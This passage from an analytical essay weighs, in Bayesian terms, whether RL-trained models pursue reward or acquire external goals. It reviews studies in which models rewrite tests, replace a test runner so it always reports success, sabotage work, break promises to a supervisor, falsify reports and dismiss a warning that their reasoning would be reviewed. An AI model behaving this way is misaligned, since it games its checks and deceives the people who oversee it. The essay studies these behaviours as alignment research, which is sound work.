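They think the gas experiment depends on such an assumption about how much more probable the prediction for black holes is if the shared assumption is true. The known arguments for it are inconclusive. A well-tested theory of physics at small scales could settle the matter, but physicists could then also use that theory to work out whether black holes radiate, and the gas experiment would add nothing.

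This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a large L. With L at 4.5, the ratio for T in the table ranges from 1.29 to 3.07, depending on values of a and b that nobody has measured. The problem matters much less to Christiano, because with L at 1.25 the ratio only ranges from 1.05 to 1.20. The charge of begging the question is too strong, at least for networks, since a person can think that a is greater than b while doubting T. But the second half of the argument applies even more to networks than to black holes, because researchers can experiment on networks directly and so have much less need of a substitute.

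### Adding more animals

Turner began his argument by noting that lots of animals do RL. Dogs, crows and elephants also seem to care about things in the world, but each species counts as a full additional observation only if it is independent of the others. Fourteen independent observations with a likelihood ratio of 1.25 would multiply the odds on X by 1.25¹⁴, or about 23, and raise someone's probability for X from 50% to 96%.

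We can multiply the ratios only if the observations are independent under each hypothesis, and they aren't. If R is true, learning that dogs have external goals would make it more likely that crows do, because it would suggest that natural selection can produce external goals even when RL tends not to.

Species also inherit traits from common ancestors, so researchers who compare species can't treat them as independent data, as the biologist Joseph Felsenstein warned in 1985. Lions, tigers and leopards almost certainly inherited their retractable claws from the same ancestor, so anyone who counted them as three separate cases of such claws evolving would be counting one case three times. Rats, monkeys and humans likewise inherited much of their dopamine system, and probably much of their parental behaviour, from common ancestors.

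A small model shows how much dependence can matter. Suppose E is certain under X for every species. Under R, there is a 0.75 chance that selection is strong enough to secure external goals in all species. Otherwise, each species has a 0.2 chance of acquiring them, independently of the others. The probability that n species all have external goals under R is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2ⁿ, and the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by this.

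| Species with external goals | Ratio in this model | Ratio if species were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.95 |
| 14 | 1.33 | 22.7 |

The ratio cannot exceed 1/0.75, or about 1.33, however many species we observe. The first species provides most of the evidence. The second multiplies the odds by only about 1.05, because once we have seen one species with external goals, the next is about 95% likely to have them under R.

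This limit would remain even if we studied unrelated species. Octopuses and bees evolved their brains largely separately from ours, and animals on another planet would share no ancestors with us, so shared ancestry would no longer be a problem. But we still wouldn't know how strongly selection favours external goals, and that uncertainty affects our expectations for every species that evolved by natural selection. For the same reason, billions of people who love their families don't count as billions of independent observations.

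Dardashti and colleagues found a similar limit for experiments with different fluids and materials. Each success makes the shared assumption more probable, but any number of successes can at most establish that assumption. Suppose the shared assumption starts at 60%, and the prediction for black holes is 90% likely if it is true and 40% likely if it is false. The prediction then starts at 70%, and no number of successful experiments can raise it above 90%. With the values they tried, three or four successes brought the probability close to the limit if the shared assumption started above 50%.

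They also concluded that physicists learn more about black holes from experiments on systems whose basic physics is less certain. Everyone already expected the experiments to succeed in a well-understood material. For the same reason, another example of a mammal protecting its young adds almost nothing to the case for X. An example of an external goal that selection had no obvious reason to favour would add more.

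All the species bear on T through X, so we must combine them into one value of L before using the formula. With a at 0.7 and b at 0.3, if the fourteen observations were independent, their combined ratio of 23 for X would become about 2.2 for T. Converting each observation's ratio from 1.25 to 1.09 and then multiplying would give about 3.5, which is more than a proof of X could justify. With the dependent species in the table, the limit of 1.33 for X becomes 1.12 for T. On these assumptions, a person at even odds who learned that every animal on Earth had external goals should become about 53% confident that networks trained by RL mostly acquire them.

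## Finding observations that separate the hypotheses

A good test of whether RL produces external goals is one whose possible results have very different probabilities under X and R.

### Expected weight of evidence

Good used the name "weight of evidence" for the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Before a test we don't know which result we will get, but we can calculate the average weight we should expect if a given hypothesis is true. For a test with two possible results, the average in favour of X if X is true is

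P(result 1|X) × log₂[P(result 1|X) / P(result 1|R)] + P(result 2|X) × log₂[P(result 2|X) / P(result 2|R)]

This is the expected weight of evidence. Swapping X and R gives the average in favour of R if R is true. Neither average can be negative, and both are zero only if the two hypotheses give every result the same probability.

The earlier figures for human goals, 99% under X and 80% under R, gave an expected weight of only 0.26 bits if X is true and 0.62 bits if R is true. A test with a result that is 90% likely under X and 20% likely under R would give more. If X is true, the test has a 90% chance of giving 2.17 bits for X and a 10% chance of giving 3 bits for R, so its expected weight is 0.9 × 2.17 − 0.1 × 3, or 1.65 bits.

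| Test | Probability of the result under X | Probability under R | Expected bits for X if X is true | Expected bits for R if R is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Strong | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 1.97 |
| Rare but striking | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The last row shows the problem with looking only for dramatic evidence. Its result would favour X by 100 to 1, but we would almost certainly not see it, and we would learn almost nothing from its absence.

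The strong test uses the figures assumed earlier for what RL would do on its own, without natural selection. The main attraction of studying artificial agents is that natural selection can't have given a neural network external goals, since it has no ancestors that had to feed their young. Experimenters can also choose what the network is rewarded for and compare copies saved before and after training. The results bear directly on T, the claim that networks trained by RL mostly acquire external goals, so they aren't weakened by having to generalize from humans to networks.

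### Moving the coin

The decisive kind of experiment separates reward from the thing that brought it during training and watches which one the agent pursues.

In 2022 Langosco and colleagues published an early version of this experiment. They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Ajeya Cotra describes a similar case in the *Appendices* to her 2022 essay. An agent learned to collect a gem in a maze, but every gem in training was yellow. Given a choice between a gem of another colour and a yellow object that wasn't a gem, it went for the yellow object. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent remains competent but pursues something its designers didn't intend.

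In 2023, Turner and colleagues examined the inner workings of a maze-solving network of this kind. In training, the goal was a piece of cheese that always lay near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They identified eleven channels that tracked the cheese's location, and by altering those channels they could partly control where the network went.

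These results are little evidence for X over R, even though the agents passed up reward to pursue a direction, a colour or a corner. R concerns agents that can tell reward apart from its usual causes, and these agents probably couldn't. They saw only the game, reward affected them only by changing their weights, and nothing in training distinguished the coin from the right-hand end. Someone who believed R should therefore have expected much the same behaviour as someone who believed X, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1. The experiments do refute the cruder idea that RL automatically copies its reward function into whatever it trains.

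### Agents that plan

Turner limited his essay to model-free methods, which don't plan ahead. A model-based agent predicts where its actions will lead and chooses the action with the best predicted outcome. Some of Turner's critics argue that a capable model-based agent will pursue reward almost by definition. If it picks the plan with the highest predicted reward and its predictions are accurate, it will pick the plan that brings the most reward, whether or not that plan involves the usual cause of reward.

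They add that model-free training can produce a network that does something similar by itself. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, and only one gives a reward. A network with no memory learns to press the left lever and keeps pressing it after the experimenter moves the reward to the right. A second network has a memory, can see its recent rewards, and is trained in a game where the reward keeps moving. It learns to switch levers after a few unrewarded presses, with no further change to its weights. Both networks are trained by the same method, but only the second follows the reward when it moves.

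This is a good argument that RL *can* produce agents that track reward, and it identifies a condition that favours them. In the second game, no lever reliably gives reward, so tracking reward is the only strategy that keeps working. Cotra similarly argues that if developers reward a model for many different things, simple habits will cover fewer cases, and working out how to get reward in each new situation will do relatively better.

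The argument is weaker as support for "usually". People plan their important decisions, yet some die for their children. Defenders can reply that people estimate future reward badly, because the thought of a suffering child is vivid enough to outweigh many pleasant years. They can add that a more capable planner would make fewer such errors. But a planner also needs some way to score the outcomes it predicts, and a model-based agent could do this in different ways. An agent that scores outcomes by accurately forecasting its own reward will pursue reward, but one that uses values it learned when reward and children's welfare went together may score a child's safety highly even when no reward will follow.

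In a later review of his essay, Turner called it the most important post he wrote in 2022, though he wished he had stated its lessons more clearly. He still thought people often assumed, mistakenly, that RL agents will maximize reward, and complained that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had done so in a talk. He was now less committed to the essay's practical advice about which goals to develop in a network, because he expected the most important systems to be language models connected to tools, without goals built into the networks.

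### Why reward hacking settles little

Language models are better subjects than the agents in the games, because their training data includes text about training and they can reason in words about how someone will score their work. Most of the recent evidence about them concerns reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, a model asked to fix a program might rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes.

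Researchers at Anthropic, led by Monte MacDiarmid, published the best-known study in November 2025. They gave models information about possible hacks, either in the prompt or through specially written documents, and then trained them by RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The models learned to hack and also behaved badly in unrelated tests, such as by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious people.

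R and X both predict the hacking itself, so it isn't evidence for R over X. If rewriting the tests brings reward, RL will strengthen that habit, as it strengthened lever-pressing in rats that worked for electric current. The bad behaviour in unrelated tests is no better as evidence for R, because a model that wants reward has no particular reason to sabotage anything when sabotage earns no reward.

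Two other studies have the same limitation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares four pairs of openly available models, where the second model in each pair is the first after further training in reasoning. Averaged across models, this training increased the rate of exploits in seven of the eight test environments. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), two small models graded their own work. When the grades determined the reward, the models inflated them, especially for summaries, without becoming more accurate. Separating the grades from the reward reduced the inflation. This fits a model that wants reward, but training also directly reinforced giving high grades.

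Hacking doesn't require RL either. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that GPT-4.1's rate of reward hacking on new tasks rose from 28% to 78% after it learned by imitating examples of relatively harmless hacks.

A test that separates X from R has to measure what a model does when its usual way of earning reward stops working, or when the person scoring it and the person it is supposed to serve want different things.

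### When the grader and the developer disagree

OpenAI's o3 model has been especially useful for separating the hypotheses, because researchers have studied copies saved during its RL training, before any safety training. Developers use safety training partly to stop models from gaming their scores, which makes it a second cause of good behaviour in a finished model. We can therefore learn as little about RL from that behaviour as from parental love in an animal that evolved to raise children.

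OpenAI's March 2026 post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* reports that over this period, o3 increasingly discussed in its written reasoning how someone might be scoring or monitoring it, in tests of both ability and alignment. In the alignment tests, the share of answers in which it remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning didn't explain the change, since the discussion of oversight also grew in a task where the length stayed about the same.

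This counts against Ngo's view that reward is a hard concept to learn, and supports Christiano's reply that capable systems would understand it during training. But a model can understand reward without wanting it, and X is consistent with a model that thinks about its grader and then does what the user asked.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simple test of what the model does with this understanding. The prompt contains a direct instruction and a hint that a different answer, an odd number, will earn the reward. Copies from late in RL training followed the hint more often than early copies or the released version of o3. A late copy sometimes followed it even after being told that doing so would be misaligned, and even when the hint was written in a notoriously unreadable programming language. When the prompt included a warning that people would review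 its reasoning, the late copy sometimes decided the warning was a bluff.

R predicted this increase more clearly than X did. Still, a model may read a hint in its prompt as part of the instructions, or it may suspect a test and choose its answer accordingly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found models that sided with users over the grader and explained that graders would reward this choice. Such a choice appears to support X, even though R predicts it.

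They avoided this problem by changing the models' beliefs through training instead of putting information in the prompt. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what an OpenAI grader rewards, and trained models to predict the text. The documents covered matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks around text in code.

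Suppose a model starts to use double quotation marks after learning that the grader rewards them. It may want the grader's approval, or it may have inferred that users also like them. Early experiments ran into this problem. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership followed a coding rule from a fictional European law because it concluded that the leadership must support the law.

So Højmark and colleagues taught one copy of a model that the grader prefers double marks and users prefer single ones, and taught another copy the reverse. The first copy will use double marks more often than the second if the model cares more about the grader, and less often if it cares more about users. The researchers checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it mostly identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to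 please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

They then applied the method to four copies of o3 saved at different stages of RL. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' preference for the grader over each other party grew during training. Preferences among the other parties changed much less, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents in general. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

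A second experiment used honesty instead of punctuation. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but a coding task then turned out to require it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

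Swapping the two parties' wishes multiplied the early copy's odds of breaking its promise by about 2 and the late copy's by about 68. The late copy largely did what it thought the grader wanted in both cases. The researchers found a similar pattern in a task where the model could falsify a report.

If the late copy had mostly cared about what its developers wanted, the difference should have been in the opposite direction. This result is therefore less likely under X than under R, but not extremely unlikely. The experiment covers one model's training run, and running each copy hundreds of times only makes the measurement of that copy more precise. The tasks were short and mostly about coding, where RL had been intense. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Suppose a result like this was 80% likely if R is right about networks and 30% likely if X is.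 The likelihood ratio is then 0.3 / 0.8, or 0.375, which would lower someone's probability for X from 50% to 27%. On the assumptions that matched Christiano's figures, human goals could multiply the odds in favor of X by at most 1.09.

Researchers have also looked for thoughts about graders that models don't write down. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 describes signs of awareness of a grader in the model's internal activity in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This suggests the model was using the representation, as R requires. The result is also compatible with X, because a model that wants to finish a task may need to know how someone will judge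 whether it is finished.

### Following a known reward and looking for a new one

A model may do what it knows the grader wants without making any effort to find out what that is. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, came closer to testing for this effort. They trained two open models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, on a wide range of coding tasks with flaws to exploit. Both models discovered the hacks without being told about them beforehand in prompts or documents. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before using a hack, and once replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success.

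Yudelson and Ivanov reasoned that a general drive for reward would have made the models improve fairly evenly on every new task where they could game the score. Instead, the models improved a lot on tasks that resembled their training and much less elsewhere. In one maze task, a model could have searched the computer's files, found the one that calculated its reward and exploited it. It usually didn't look, though it exploited the file on the few occasions when it found it. The researchers concluded that their training had taught a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them, rather than a drive to maximize reward. They also found almost no bad behaviour in tests where there was no obvious reward to gain.

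X predicted the uneven improvement better than R did. But a model that wanted reward might also fail to look for it if it was bad at exploring, and Yudelson and Ivanov think limited ability explains some of the result. They say a small penalty on long answers during training may also have discouraged searching. They also can't rule out that longer or better RL would have produced a more consistent desire for reward.

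Højmark and colleagues tested reward-hacking versions of the same two models, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained. On short programming tasks, the hacking version of GPT-OSS responded much more to what it believed the grader preferred than the original did. Averaged over the three opposing parties, opposite beliefs made a difference of 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the hacking version. For Kimi, the difference rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the hacks that these models had learned, so the researchers concluded that at least some of what the models had learned was general.

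The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different things. Højmark and colleagues gave the models a belief about the reward and tested whether they acted on it. Yudelson and Ivanov left the models to find the reward themselves. A person might similarly do any task their employer offers a bonus for, but never search the company's rules for ways to earn more. Under R, the desire for reward outweighs other goals when they conflict, so the first kind of test bears on R more directly. The second kind better shows how far a model would go to get reward.

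### What models copy from text

Agents in video games start with random weights, but a language model has already been trained on a huge amount of human writing when RL begins. Almost any goal it later displays could therefore come from that text instead of from RL. It might help a user because the people in its training text help one another. It might also do what a grader rewards because the text describes students who study only for the exam, or AI systems that exploit their rewards.

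Text affects the evidence in the same way as natural selection, except that text can produce the behaviour that either hypothesis predicts. Suppose RL alone would make a model side with its grader 80% of the time if R is true and 10% of the time if X is true. Seeing it side with the grader then favours R by 8 to 1. If there is also an independent 40% chance that text would produce this behaviour without RL, the probabilities rise to 88% and 46%, and the evidence favours R by only 1.9 to 1.

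Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, found signs of this problem when they tried to reproduce the Anthropic results with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they report that training on documents about reward hacking, before any RL, significantly raised the misalignment scores of two of their four models. Anthropic had reported no such rise. They also trained comparison models with the same RL but with the flaws in the tasks removed, and the scores of one of these drifted slightly towards misalignment too. Without that comparison, the researchers would have attributed to hacking an effect that came partly from elsewhere in the training.

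Comparing copies of one model before and after RL solves part of the problem. In the o3 experiments and in the four pairs of reasoning models, both copies had the same pretraining, so text alone can't explain why they differ. Højmark and colleagues also wrote documents that described what each party wanted but didn't show models acting on it, so the models had no behaviour to copy. Yudelson and Ivanov planted no documents.

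None of these controls removes the original training text. RL might have drawn out a character that the model had already learned from that text, and a network never trained on text about graders might not have developed the same tendency. In a comment on *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment*, a reader suggested that recent training text contains examples of coding assistants that hack but are otherwise harmless, and that Kimi may have learned that role. If so, its lack of wider bad behaviour may be due more to its training text than to RL.

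A cleaner experiment would train two language models from scratch, one on text without discussion of rewards, graders or machine learning, and then give both the same RL. It would be expensive, and the filtered text would still often mention salaries, school exams and people seeking approval. But if both models came to side with their graders to the same extent, descriptions of AI systems gaming their rewards would no longer plausibly explain it.

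### Results that could move sceptics on either side

Cotra argued in 2022 that powerful models trained by RL would learn to do whatever earned the most reward, which she called playing the training game. In the appendices, she described evidence that would probably change her view a lot if researchers produced it many times in different areas. They would first show that a model has some ability, such as recognizing the colour red, and choose a form of RL that should encourage the model to use it, such as rewarding it for approaching red objects. They would then predict that the model would do something else, perhaps approach purple objects because training more naturally produces that goal, and show that the prediction was correct.

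This requires more than the coin experiment showed. That agent lost no reward during training by running to the right, whereas Cotra's agent would keep missing reward it could get. Such a failure is improbable under R, so seeing it would be strong evidence against R, and predicting it in advance would prevent researchers from choosing a convenient example afterwards. Yudelson and Ivanov's maze comes fairly close, since the model could exploit the reward file but usually didn't look for it. But the failure occurred in a new task rather than during training, and the researchers had expected the hacking to spread further than it did.

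Cotra also warned that experiments at the time would reveal little, because models were not creative enough, or aware enough of their own situation, to play the training game. That reason for ignoring experiments is much weaker now that models reason at length about their graders.

Even the strongest results for R don't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or only as a means, and Højmark and colleagues state that their method can't distinguish the two. In the comments on the toy environment post, one commenter argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would not exploit such an obvious hint, because doing so would expose it. The post's author replied that the late copy of o3 had not yet received any safety training, so it had little reason to expect bad consequences from obvious misbehaviour. The author thinks nobody can currently tell which kind of motive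 it had. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to the desire for reward are at least about as plausible, so R and X may not cover every possibility.

Researchers could also use planted beliefs to test this, by convincing one copy of a model that nothing it does in a task can affect its later training or use, although the grader will still score it. The model should still side with the grader if it wants a high score for its own sake, but lose interest if it wants the score only to gain influence later. Suppose it would side with the grader 80% of the time in the first case and 25% in the second. The expected weight of evidence is then about one bit, whichever motive the model has. But seeking approval may have become a habit that outlasts the original reason for it. If that raises the 25% to 60%, the expected weight falls to about 0.15 bits, which is less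 than Christiano's figures give for observing what humans care about.
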